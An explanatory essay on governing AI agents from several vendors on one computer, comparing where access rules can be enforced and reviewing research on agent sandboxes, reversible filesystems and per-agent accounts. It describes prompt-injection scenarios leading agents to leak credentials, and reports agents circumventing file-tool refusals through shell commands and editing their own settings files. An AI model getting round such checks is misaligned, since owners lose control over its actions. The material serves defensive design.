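# Governing Several AI Agents on One Computer

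## Several AI agents on one computer: the parts and the problem

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, and carries them out through tools. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and other people use them to sort mail or search the web. Many people now keep agents from two or three companies on the same computer, where the agents share files and often passwords. Governing such a computer means deciding what each agent may do, enforcing those decisions, and keeping records detailed enough to explain what happened. Operating systems have long done this for people who share a machine, and cloud companies do it for customers who share hardware. It is less clear how far their methods apply to agents whose makers never coordinated and whose inner workings the computer's owner cannot change.

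### The parts

An AI model on its own only produces output. The harness, the vendor's software around the model, runs the model's tool calls and asks the user for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the combination of model and harness as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The host is the computer on which the agents run, including its operating system. It may also be a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one.

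In computer security, a principal is an identity that can hold permissions and be recorded as the source of actions. Reid and colleagues reserve the word for the human or organization behind an agent, but security engineers also apply it to accounts and programs, so an agent can be a principal in its own right. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that gives its holder access to a service, and the service generally has no way to identify the holder.

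An operating system normally decides what a program may open by checking which account started it. An agent runs under the account of the user who starts it, as does every command the agent launches, so it can open any file the user can. It can also get the user's credentials, because development tools tend to keep them in the user's home folder or in variables that other programs in the session can read. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) lists remote-login keys, cloud credentials and code-hosting tokens among the things an unconfined agent can reach. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) adds the sessions that the account already has open.

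An agent gets all this access by default unless the owner gives it an account of its own. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 61.7% of practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out root access (full administrative control). An agent in an ordinary account usually lacks root access, but it can often reach sensitive data and personal information as soon as it starts.

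Harnesses compensate by asking the user to approve or refuse each risky step before the agent takes it. Zhao examined 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions and calculated that approval prompts for individual actions would have interrupted about 53% of them, or about 29% with a list of pre-approved commands. People who face that many prompts start approving without reading, or switch the prompts off. Zhao has a stake in these figures because the paper presents a system meant to replace such prompts, but complaints about too many prompts are common. The harness's check also falls short of what security engineers call a reference monitor, a check that every access must pass, that the checked program cannot alter, and that is simple enough to verify.

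A sandbox is a firmer control that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, and the operating system can enforce it without prompting anyone. Some vendors ship one with their agents, but Nagashima points out that its coverage depends on the application, the configuration and how the agent connects to other software. One vendor's sandbox also does not restrict another vendor's agent. Sandboxes protect the host better than they protect remote services. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a sandbox may not stop an agent from misusing a remote service through a legitimate credential.

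Someone other than the agent or its user can also cause that kind of misuse through prompt injection, which is text in a file, page or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The malicious text can be in a repository's files, in a bug report or on a website. If the agent has a broad token, it can then use that token to carry out the injected instruction.

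### How common the arrangement is

Programmers commonly use more than one AI tool, though it is hard to say how many do. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *AI Coding Agents*. At work, 39% used Claude Code, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex, 12% Cursor, 9% JetBrains' own AI tools, 7% OpenCode and 6% Google Antigravity. These shares add up to 110%, so some developers must have used more than one, but the sum gives only a weak lower bound on how many. Claude Code was the most-used tool for 31% of developers, so about 8% used it at work but relied more on another tool.

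A smaller survey points to much heavier overlap. In *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer with 906 responses, most respondents used between two and four AI tools, and 55% regularly used agents. A common layout was a split screen, with Claude Code in a terminal and a code editor beside it for reviewing the changes. Sawers (2026), in *Developers love Claude Code, but Microsoft’s reach gives Copilot the enterprise edge*, cautions that the respondents were volunteers from the newsletter's readership, which leans toward experienced engineers. Some of the two to four tools may also not be agents.

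People who prefer single-agent workflows may still have several agents installed. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, 68% of 1,100 people surveyed in late April 2026 preferred single-agent setups to multi-agent ones. The question was about whether they coordinate or monitor several agents in their workflows, not how many they have installed. For single-agent work, Stack Overflow lists GitHub Copilot at 65% and Claude Code at 50%. If both shares describe the same group, at least 15% of people with a "single-agent" workflow named both products.

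Code repositories, the shared folders in which projects keep their code and its history, are a third source of evidence. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the configuration files of five vendors' tools and found them in 2,853 repositories. Of these, 71% were set up for exactly one tool and 12% for two or more. The rest had only AGENTS.md, a file that tells any vendor's agent in ordinary language how to work in the project. The 12% probably understates how many projects use several tools, since a developer can run an agent without committing a file for it. A later census of popular repositories, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), found 6,006 with an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md, the file that Claude Code reads. About 40% had both, usually with one pointing to the other, which suggests that many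 projects expect agents from more than one vendor.

None of this proves that the agents run at the same time. Zhao writes that developers increasingly run different vendors' agents in parallel, and JetBrains has a product in preview, Air, for combining several agents in one workflow, but I wouldn't infer a usage rate from either. Whether the agents run simultaneously matters less for governance than it seems, because files and processes can outlast the task that created them. An agent that ran on Monday can therefore affect one that starts on Tuesday.

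### Dana's workstation

Dana, a developer at a small company, has three agents running on her workstation, each from a different vendor. Agent A is a coding agent she uses in the terminal. Agent B is a coding agent built into her editor. Agent C is an always-on assistant that reads her mail and browses the web. Real products like Agent C include Microsoft's Scout, which draws on a worker's chat, email and calendar, and the open-source OpenClaw.

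Six resources matter on this machine.

| Resource | What it is | Whose work calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | The code of the company's product, with its history | Agents A and B |
| Customer data file | An export of customer records that Dana once needed to reproduce a bug | None of the three |
| Deployment token | A credential that lets its holder put a new version of the product on the company's servers | Agent A, when Dana asks for a release |
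| Mailbox | Dana's work mail, open to any sender | Agent C |
| Internet | Every site and service that the workstation can reach | All three, for different purposes |
| Agents' settings files | The files from which each harness learns its agent's permissions, tools and automatic commands | None of the three; Dana edits them |

Dana installed each agent in the usual way, so all three run under her account and nothing enforces the last column. Agent B can read the customer records, and Agent C can read the deployment token. Agents A and B can get into the mailbox because the token Agent C uses to sign in to it is stored in a file that Dana's account can open. The settings files are a particular risk because an agent that can write to them can loosen its own limits or those of the other two.

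### Why a designed team is a different case

Much of the research on multi-agent systems concerns teams that one developer builds. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a typical team for software work. A planner agent coordinates, a requirements agent extracts what the program must do, and a coding and testing agent writes it. The planner holds authority from a human user and delegates limited parts of it to the other two agents. A developer who builds the whole team can make each agent stay within the authority delegated to it and can decide how the agents communicate. For such teams, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, so that software can check each message.

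Dana has no place to put such a form, because her agents do not send each other messages. They interact through the repository, the mailbox and the settings files. Their vendors also have no shared way of stating rules. Galster and colleagues identified eight mechanisms for configuring coding agents, but only two existed in all five tools they compared. Four of the tools read project settings from files with different names and layouts, while Copilot took them from GitHub's website. If Dana wants to keep every agent out of the customer data file, she may have to write the rule three times and rely on three harnesses to interpret it the same way. She could write the rule once in an AGENTS.md file, but it would only be a request to the model.

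Common protocols exist, and JetBrains' editors can accept dozens of agents through one of them. However, a protocol cannot guarantee that an agent uses it for everything. Zhao's system, for example, offers agents safer file and command tools through a widely used protocol, but its security guarantees hold only if someone has disabled or intercepted the tools already built into each harness.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents, and Dana's workstation fits their scheme awkwardly. In the simplest tier, one organization sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium through which the agents interact. Dana's company fully controls only the host. It owns the medium and can uninstall any of the agents, but it did not design them and may have little say over how a vendor's next update changes their behavior. Agent C also reads mail from strangers,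 some of whom may use agents to write it, and Reid and colleagues warn that an outside agent like this takes a system out of the simplest tier.

### Four failures to survive

The simplest problem is an agent's mistake. Dana asks Agent A to clear out old files, and it also deletes the customer data file, or it rewrites half the repository and breaks the program. No attacker was involved, and the operating system allowed every step. Practitioners seem aware of this risk, as 69.2% of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* were less likely to grant permission to delete files. But on Dana's machine, the harm a mistake can do depends on what her account can access, however small the task.

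Injected text can mislead an agent that is otherwise working well. Suppose a stranger's message contains instructions aimed at any assistant that reads it, and Agent C follows them. Agent C can access the deployment token and the customer records and send them over the internet. Taking the token away from Agent C would help, but Agent C might still save a summary of the message in the project's notes. Agent A could then read the summary before the next release and act on it with a token that it legitimately holds. A rule applied to each agent separately would not catch this.

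Agents can also work against each other with no attacker and no obvious error. If agents A and B open the same file and A saves its changes first, B can erase them by saving a version based on the older copy. Edits to different lines can also conflict. If A renames a function while B adds a call to the old name, both saves succeed but the program stops working. Worse, the two agents may keep undoing each other's changes because each is correctly following its own instructions. Testing either agent alone would probably not reveal the problem.

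It may also be impossible to trace an action to the agent responsible. One morning the company's servers are running a new version of the product that Dana did not release. The servers' records show her token, and the workstation's records show a process under her account, which could belong to any of the three agents. The repository's history may not identify the agent either. Zarzycki found that coding tools differ in whether they mark their contributions, and that 7.5% of repositories with rules on commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) prohibit such marks. The agents' own logs are weak evidence if the agents can edit them. Even a trustworthy log might show only that Agent A ran the release, and omit the message to Agent C that set it off.

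## Choosing where each rule is enforced

Suppose Dana decides that none of her agents may open the customer data file. She can write that in an instruction file, enter it in each vendor's settings, or add a script that checks every tool call. She can also put the rule outside the agents' software, in the operating system, in a relay that handles all network traffic, or in the software that runs a virtual machine containing the agents. Her choice determines which agents the rule binds and who can undo it.

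### Six places for a rule

| Place | What it can observe | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | Nothing; the model weighs it against everything else it reads | Agents that read the text, when the model complies | Anyone who can edit the file, including the agents |
| Vendor's settings | Whatever the vendor chose to make configurable | One vendor's agent | Dana, the vendor through an update, and sometimes the agent |
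| Check on each tool call | The tool's name and inputs, such as the text of a command | Agents whose harness runs the check | Anyone who can edit the settings that switch it on |
| Operating system kernel | The process, its account, the operation, and the path or address | Every vendor's agent on the host | The host's administrator |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the contents if it can decrypt them | Every program whose traffic must pass through it | Whoever runs the proxy |
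| Layer beneath a virtual machine | The whole machine's disk, memory and traffic | Everything inside the virtual machine | Whoever controls the physical computer |

An instruction file is easy to write, and models often follow it, but they also fail to, even when nobody is attacking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that unfollowed instructions were behind 56 of them. In 38 reports, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, the harness had dropped it while condensing a long session. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow those the harness had dropped.

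Settings are firmer because the harness's code applies them, but Dana can change only the settings the vendor provides. Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in file tools of six harnesses and found that Claude Code and OpenCode accepted rules for particular paths, while Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot accepted no custom rules. By default, Claude Code asked the user before accessing files outside the project folder, Gemini CLI refused, and Cursor allowed the access.

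Some harnesses also let the user attach a script, called a hook, that runs before each tool call and can block it. A hook checks the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. For example, an ordinary-looking build command can start a script that reads a login key.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or reach the network. A rule in the kernel therefore covers the customer data file whichever tool or vendor's agent tries to open it. Windows and Linux both have products that set such rules. However, the kernel can treat Agents A and B differently only if it can tell them apart, and all three agents currently run under Dana's user account.

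A proxy relays network traffic and can refuse destinations that are not on a list. It may stop Agent A from sending the customer records to an unlisted site, but it can't stop Agent A from reading them. A hypervisor, the layer beneath a virtual machine, provides the machine's virtual disk and network connection. If Dana leaves the customer data file off that disk, and out of any folder she shares with the virtual machine, no agent inside can open it. But the hypervisor treats three agents in one virtual machine as a single computer, so it can't apply a different rule to each.

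Only the kernel, the proxy and the hypervisor bind every vendor's agent alike.

### Anderson's three tests

The standard for judging where to enforce a rule comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried that a malicious user who could run programs on the machine might alter the operating system that was supposed to restrain that user. The problem was worse because companies outside the Air Force's control had written the operating systems, and Dana is in a similar position with her vendors.

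The three tests define a reference monitor: it checks every access, the programs it governs can't alter it, and it is small and simple enough to verify. The panel's low opinion of break-in exercises helps explain the third test. Anderson pointed out that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown.

| Place | Does it check every access? | Is it safe from the agent? | Can someone verify it? |
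|---|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | No | No, injected text can override it | No |
| Vendor's settings | Only for the tools they cover | Not if the agent can write the file | Partly |
| Check on each tool call | Every call it covers, but not what a command does next | Not if the agent can switch it off | Partly |
| Operating system kernel | Yes, for files and connections | Yes, unless the agent gains administrator rights | The rule, yes; the whole kernel, hardly |
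| Network proxy | Only if something blocks direct connections | Yes, if the agent cannot reach its settings | A list of addresses, yes |
| Layer beneath a virtual machine | Yes, for whatever enters or leaves | Yes, barring a flaw in the hypervisor | Partly; its rules are few |

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), by Li, Huang and colleagues, applied the same tests to a range of agent defenses, and its grades are somewhat more lenient than these. Rules in a prompt fail all three tests in both sets of grades. But Li and colleagues rate hooks as impossible to bypass or tamper with, which seems generous for a machine like Dana's, where an agent may be able to edit the file that switches the hook on. They do add that a check is impossible to bypass only "for the path it covers."

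They also give sandboxes on the host full marks, including for verifiability, which they judge by whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson's test also concerns the mechanism's size. Researchers have proved a small kernel called seL4 correct, but desktop kernels are far larger. Dana can check that her rule matches her intent, but she has to trust the code that applies it.

### Tests on working agents

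*Ring-0 by Default*, by Li and colleagues, argues that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system but lacks its protections. The title refers to ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. To test the argument, they looked in agents for counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as access checks and memory limits. Eleven had carried over intact, 65 were missing, and 26 existed but depended on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent could get around. The other 14 worked differently from the originals, often in ways that defeat the usual defenses.

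The 65 gaps are in the agents, and some of them matter less on a well-run host. For example, if Claude Code sets no memory limit for its tasks, Dana can set one in Linux. Four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtualization and sandboxing. All four operate at the boundary between agent and host, so an owner who can't change the agents can still enforce rules there.

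Documentation often doesn't show whether a limit is enforced by code or by a sentence in the prompt, so Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment, with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In others, a real model chose the actions, and the team repeated each case five times. They judged the outcome by inspecting the container afterward, not by relying on the agent's report.

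The main finding was that access checks applied to individual tools, not to the process as a whole. With approvals off, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. A real model running in Gemini CLI used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Claude Code's and Codex CLI's file tools didn't refuse such writes with approvals off. By default, Claude Code relied on an approval prompt and Codex CLI on a kernel sandbox.

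Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked addresses, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three harnesses. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, although the harness would not have blocked a shell command.

With approvals off, all three agents could write to their own settings files, although the experiment did not show that the harness would then adopt the changes. Under every harness, a process could also read secrets in the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Dana's agents all run as the same user, so an agent from one vendor could read these secrets from another vendor's agent.

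The experiments confirmed the team's earlier analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, refined it for seven, and changed two verdicts from missing to partly present. But 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the team's reading of documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. All the experiments used one model and ran without a person present to answer prompts. Five identical results in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The finding about individual tools is more reliable than the totals because the scripted runs don't depend on a model, though it could still change with the next version of each product.

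In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) had made a related argument in May about always-on assistants like Agent C. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel that should restrain it. They tried 16 attacks on four assistants, each installed in a virtual machine that they could roll back to a clean copy before every test. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what the assistant did. They left out coding agents because, they said, vendors control those more tightly. The experiments by Li and colleagues make that distinction harder to defend.

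All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw in its default configuration. Seven worked on IronClaw, which its developers built with security in mind, and seven on the deliberately small Nanobot. The NemoClaw result is the most useful for Dana because NemoClaw wraps an unmodified OpenClaw in a container and filters its network traffic, which is roughly what an owner can do without the vendor's help.

The wrapper stopped five attacks. The assistant could no longer alter its own program, change its configuration, collect secrets from its environment or from stored files, or fetch an arbitrary web page. Eleven attacks still worked, and many of these happened inside the assistant, such as one user obtaining another's data or an add-on rewriting the assistant's memory. The assistant would also still message people it had no reason to contact. The filter has to allow the assistant's messaging service and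 presumably can't distinguish legitimate recipients from others.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because NemoClaw ran on a different messaging service. Pirch and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks, but results in their appendix suggest it can matter quite a lot. When they replaced their main model, an open Qwen model, with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without further tailoring. The number that worked on IronClaw fell only from seven to six. A more careful model can clearly reduce the damage, but Dana can't inspect that caution or count on it remaining after the next update.

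### What the host cannot see

Suppose Agent A has permission to write to a folder of old reports, and it deletes the folder. Dana may have asked for the deletion, or she may have asked the agent to archive the folder and it deleted it by mistake. Zhong and colleagues found a report of an agent making this error. In both cases, the kernel receives the same requests to remove the same files, from the same program under the same account.

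A kernel rule is in effect a function of what the kernel knows:

decision = f(principal, operation, path)

Both deletions have the same inputs (Agent A, delete, old reports), so any such rule must treat them the same way. If it permits the deletion Dana wanted, it also permits the mistaken one. A more detailed rule about paths wouldn't help, because the deletions differ in purpose, which appears in Dana's request but not in the system call.

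A proxy has the same difficulty. When Agent A uploads source code to the company's code-hosting service, the address is the same whether the agent is saving its work or copying the code into a stranger's project. A proxy that can decrypt the traffic might detect which project receives the code, but not which one Dana intended.

*AgenticOS* (2026) points out that system calls such as opening a file or making a connection are neutral on their own, but a program can combine them to do far more than its task requires. It proposes a new kind of operating system that would check whether each outside effect fits the declared task and give the agent only narrow abilities created for that task. This would let the system take the task into account when enforcing rules, but someone would have to declare the task accurately.

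Without that input, the host can refuse both deletions, which makes Agent A less useful, or ask Dana about each one, which brings back the approval prompts that people learn to click through. It can also allow the deletions in a way that lets Dana undo them.

### Making changes reversible

Zhong and colleagues arrived at reversibility by studying 290 reports of problems with 13 harnesses, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues that users filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The team classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its work.

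Of the 207 reports of harm or attack, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. About 42% involved harm outside the project folder. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

The causes overlap. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, the harness to 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, and prompt injection appeared in only 21. Another cause, shell commands that escaped the rules on built-in tools, appeared in 77, which fits the later experiments by Li and colleagues. These counts are not rates, because people rarely file a report when an agent behaves well and popular products collect more complaints than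 obscure ones.

The proposed remedy is YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", in which a harness lets the agent act without asking. YoloFS is a filesystem that runs inside the Linux kernel, between the agent's commands and the real files. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS holds the change in a separate area and shows the agent the files as if the change had been made. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the changed files, so the agent can notice a mistake and return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, because the agent can't commit its own changes.

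Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS checks reads before they happen. The user can allow or deny access to a path, make it read-only, or choose to be asked when a program tries to use it. Each rule applies to the path, whatever command the agent uses, and the user can change the rules while the agent is working.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code performed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of those, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. The real files were still intact in all 11 cases, so a user could have rejected the changes.

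Those three failures show that a list of changed files isn't enough to determine why they were changed. YoloFS leaves that judgment to the user, who knows the purpose, and keeps the changes reversible until the user decides. If Agent A deleted Dana's old reports when she had asked for an archive, she would see the deletion in the review and could discard it. She would still have to read the review, which might list hundreds of files after a long session.

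YoloFS did not slow down ordinary work much. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex CLI also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS. The projects in the damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the eight successes may not carry over to a real repository. A filesystem also cannot recall a message or undo a release to the company's servers.

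### Whether the harness must supply the purpose

Li et al. and Pirch et al. both want rules enforced outside the model, in code that works the same way however the model behaves. Their reasoning is hard to fault where an attacker is involved, because injected text that can change what an agent does can also change the reason it gives. If a rule relaxes when the agent gives a good explanation, an attacker can try to make the agent produce one.

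Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a second model to judge whether an action is safe. Li and colleagues found that both products blocked the action whenever the second model failed to respond properly, as they should. But in both products the second model reads text that the agent controls, and in Codex CLI it also receives the agent's own justification. Li and colleagues didn't try to persuade either model to approve a harmful action, so it is unknown how easily an agent could do so.

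The opposing case is that a host can enforce its rules perfectly and still permit the wrong thing. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a network filter that can't recognize a malicious database query inside an ordinary web request. A prompt injection breaks no system-call rule when it arrives, because the kernel treats it as ordinary data. An agent that writes a file because of a poisoned note is also making a legitimate system call. The paper also argues that checks on meaning are insufficient alone, since a hook can approve a tool call and then miss what a program started by that call does.

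AgentKernel would combine the two. It would establish who authorized a task, label untrusted content before the model reads it, and keep those labels when the agent stores something in memory. It would then tie the permission for each tool call to the system calls that follow, and use monitoring in the kernel to catch a program that exceeds what the user approved. AgentKernel is still a proposal, and the paper lists an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as its contributions, but no measured deployment.

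Li and colleagues agree that enforcing rules outside the model is necessary, but they don't consider it sufficient, and they want a record linking each action to the input that caused it. The two camps mainly disagree about how far to trust a statement of purpose, which should depend on where the statement comes from. Dana's own request is good evidence of what she wants, but an agent's summary of it is weaker, particularly after the agent has read a stranger's mail.

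Dana can supply some of the purpose without a vendor's help. Before asking for a cleanup, she could give Agent A permission to delete files in one folder for the next hour, and withdraw it afterward. The kernel would still have no information about the cleanup, but it would block a mistaken deletion the next day. This works for occasional risky jobs, but it would be tedious for the hundreds of small operations in a coding session, and it wouldn't prevent a mistake made within the hour.

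For those, layered checks work better, provided that a statement of purpose can only narrow what the host allows. Zou and colleagues build a similar principle into AgentKernel, where actions are denied by default and must satisfy every applicable policy. On Dana's workstation, the kernel would keep all three agents out of the customer data file whatever reason they gave, and the proxy would limit where they could send data. Within those limits, a harness could pass Dana's request to a checker, which could flag a deletion when she had asked for an archive.

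That last layer depends on each vendor's cooperation. Agent software needs adapters to connect to AgentKernel. Even YoloFS, which does its work in the kernel, relies on a harness hook to send each command through it. YoloFS reports connections to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, three of the six harnesses it compares. Dana would need a working connection for each of her three agents, and any vendor could break one in an update. If the broken hook only passed along her purpose, she could no longer catch that agent's mistaken deletions, but the customer data file would stay closed. If the hook also put the agent behind the protected filesystem, she would lose that protection too.

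## Giving each agent its own account and permissions

The kernel can't apply different rules to Dana's three agents while they all run under her account. To change that, she has to find every agent on the machine, name an owner for each, and give each its own account. Each account starts with no access, and she adds what the agent's tasks need. She then has to protect the settings files. The order matters because permissions set for Agent A don't restrict an agent she has forgotten.

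### Finding the agents and naming their owners

Some agents are ordinary applications, but others are editor extensions, packages that a developer installs with one command, or single files that run without installation. A list of installed applications therefore misses some of them. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, from November 2026, explains that Intune, the company's service for managing work computers, inventories only registered Windows programs and Windows Store apps. Agent B is an extension, so Dana's employer would see the editor but not the agent inside it. Agent A might not appear either.

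Microsoft's security software, Defender, looks for the agents themselves. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender and Intune would help find unmanaged agents for Agent 365, its console for overseeing agents. OpenClaw was the first agent Defender could detect. By June, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) listed more than 20 types that Defender could detect on Windows and macOS, although Microsoft's product documentation mentions only Windows. The list includes terminal agents, desktop apps, editors and extensions from competing vendors.

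Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code in 15 project folders is a single entry. Each entry lists the agent's version, process and user, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. Administrators can use that last item to decide which agents to look at first. The Agent 365 registry also shows them every computer on which an agent has been found, according to *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026).

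This doesn't require the vendors' cooperation, but Defender has to recognize the agent, and the feature is still in preview. Defender would probably miss an assistant that a colleague wrote. To find what it misses, Dana can manually check running processes, programs that start at login, scheduled tasks, editor extensions and the settings folders that harnesses leave in her home folder. She could also look in a proxy's log for connections to AI companies' servers, though an agent that runs its model on the computer might make none.

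Microsoft Intune can now mark a Windows computer as noncompliant if it contains a forbidden program, such as an unwanted agent, and the company can then block that computer from its resources. The feature entered public preview in November. The block covers the whole computer, even while the agent is idle, so Dana could lose her work mail over a program she tried once. The preview also can't target editor extensions, packages from npm (a popular source of JavaScript programs) or standalone files.

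Each agent on the list needs an owner who decides what it may access, responds when it misbehaves and removes it when nobody uses it. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and the first question it raised was who owns each one. The user Defender records for an agent is a reasonable first guess at its owner, and on this workstation the guess is right because Dana installed all three agents. But the customer records they can reach belong to the company, so whoever is responsible for those records there should decide whether an agent may read them.

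### A separate identity for each agent

In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row is a principal, each column is a resource, and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform on the resource. To decide on a request, the system looks up one cell:

allow operation o by principal p on resource r only if o is in M[p, r]

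Agents that run under Dana's account all use her row, which has to contain at least everything that she or any of them needs:

M[Dana, r] ⊇ Dana's needs ∪ A's needs ∪ B's needs ∪ C's needs

Agent C reads mail from strangers, yet it can open the deployment token because Dana and Agent A need the token for releases. File permissions can't fix this, because any rule that blocked Agent C would also block Dana. The problem extends beyond the computer. Shteinberg shows that a desktop assistant with no cloud permissions of its own could reach a company's stored data and encryption keys through its user's account.

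Android solved a similar problem by giving each app its own user ID at installation. The Linux kernel then separates apps the way it separates the accounts of different people. The apps' makers don't have to coordinate, or even know of each other, which makes Android the closest precedent for Dana's situation. However, Android apps have always started with a private folder and needed permission to access anything else, while desktop agents are usually built to use their user's whole home folder.

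Dana can still imitate Android without any vendor's agreement, using tools that Windows, Linux and macOS have had for years. She creates three accounts without administrator rights, moves the repository to a folder outside her home folder, and starts each agent under its own account. Agent C is the easiest to move because it runs in the background, and Agent A only needs a different start command. Agent B is harder because an extension normally runs under the same account as its editor. Some editors can run their window in Dana's account and their extensions and commands in another. If hers can't, she has to run the whole editor under Agent B's account.

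Windows also has accounts designed for agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced them in October, with the idea that a user would share files with an agent as she would with a family member on the same computer. As of that December, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the accounts were a preview feature, off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on. Each agent got its own account and a separate desktop, called a workspace. It could ask for access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads, and the user could always allow access, decide each time, or never allow it.

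That choice applies to the six folders as a group, so an agent that needs only Documents could also read Dana's export of customer records if it is still in Downloads. The feature began with Microsoft's own agent, Copilot Actions, and other developers have to build support for it.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* announced a preview of a broader feature, session isolation. It gives an agent its own account, clipboard and input devices, and Windows attributes whatever happens in the session to that account. The first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. That might suit Agent C's background work, but Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* recommends an arrangement in which coding agents stay in the user's session and Microsoft's identity service, Entra, "will help distinguish" the agent's actions from the person's.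 For Agents A and B, an ordinary account is therefore still the more dependable way to get a separate identity.

### Starting from no access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, a principle they called least privilege. They also advised designers to deny access by default and list what is allowed. If Dana forgets to list something an agent needs, the agent fails and she notices. If she lists what is forbidden and forgets the customer data file, the agent can access it, and she may not notice because everything seems to work.

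A new account can already open any files and folders that all users of the computer can access. Dana should check that these don't include her home folder or an old shared folder. A sandbox can be stricter and deny access to every path that its policy doesn't list.

Another weakness of ordinary file permissions is that they are discretionary, meaning that a file's owner and any program running as the owner can change them. When Agent A ran as Dana, it could have restored access to a file that she had restricted. Separate accounts largely fix this for Dana's files, but an agent still owns the files it creates and can give others access to them. Under mandatory control, an administrator sets rules that neither the owner nor the owner's programs can change.

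**Windows.** Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) come close to mandatory control for the agents that use them. A developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and Windows restricts the task to them. The release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the server's configuration, but it can't alter the configuration, even if the model selects that as the quickest solution. MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026.

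In November, Microsoft began rolling out an Intune policy that limits what any such container can access. An administrator can mark a folder as denied, read-only or read-write, and can limit network access. When an agent requests a container, Windows refuses anything beyond these limits. The policy initially covers process containers, the lighter kind that run within the user's session, for GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

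The ceiling applies only to agents that request a container. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) listed Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the products that supported MXC in October, and Claude Code among those still to come. A developer who supports MXC may put the whole agent in the container, or only the code that the model generates, in which case the harness keeps the user's access. A skilled owner may be able to run an agent in a container without the vendor's help, because Microsoft publishes MXC's source code with a launcher that runs a given command under a given policy. MXC's developers warned against treating any policy in the June preview as a security boundary, so anyone trying this should use the later release.

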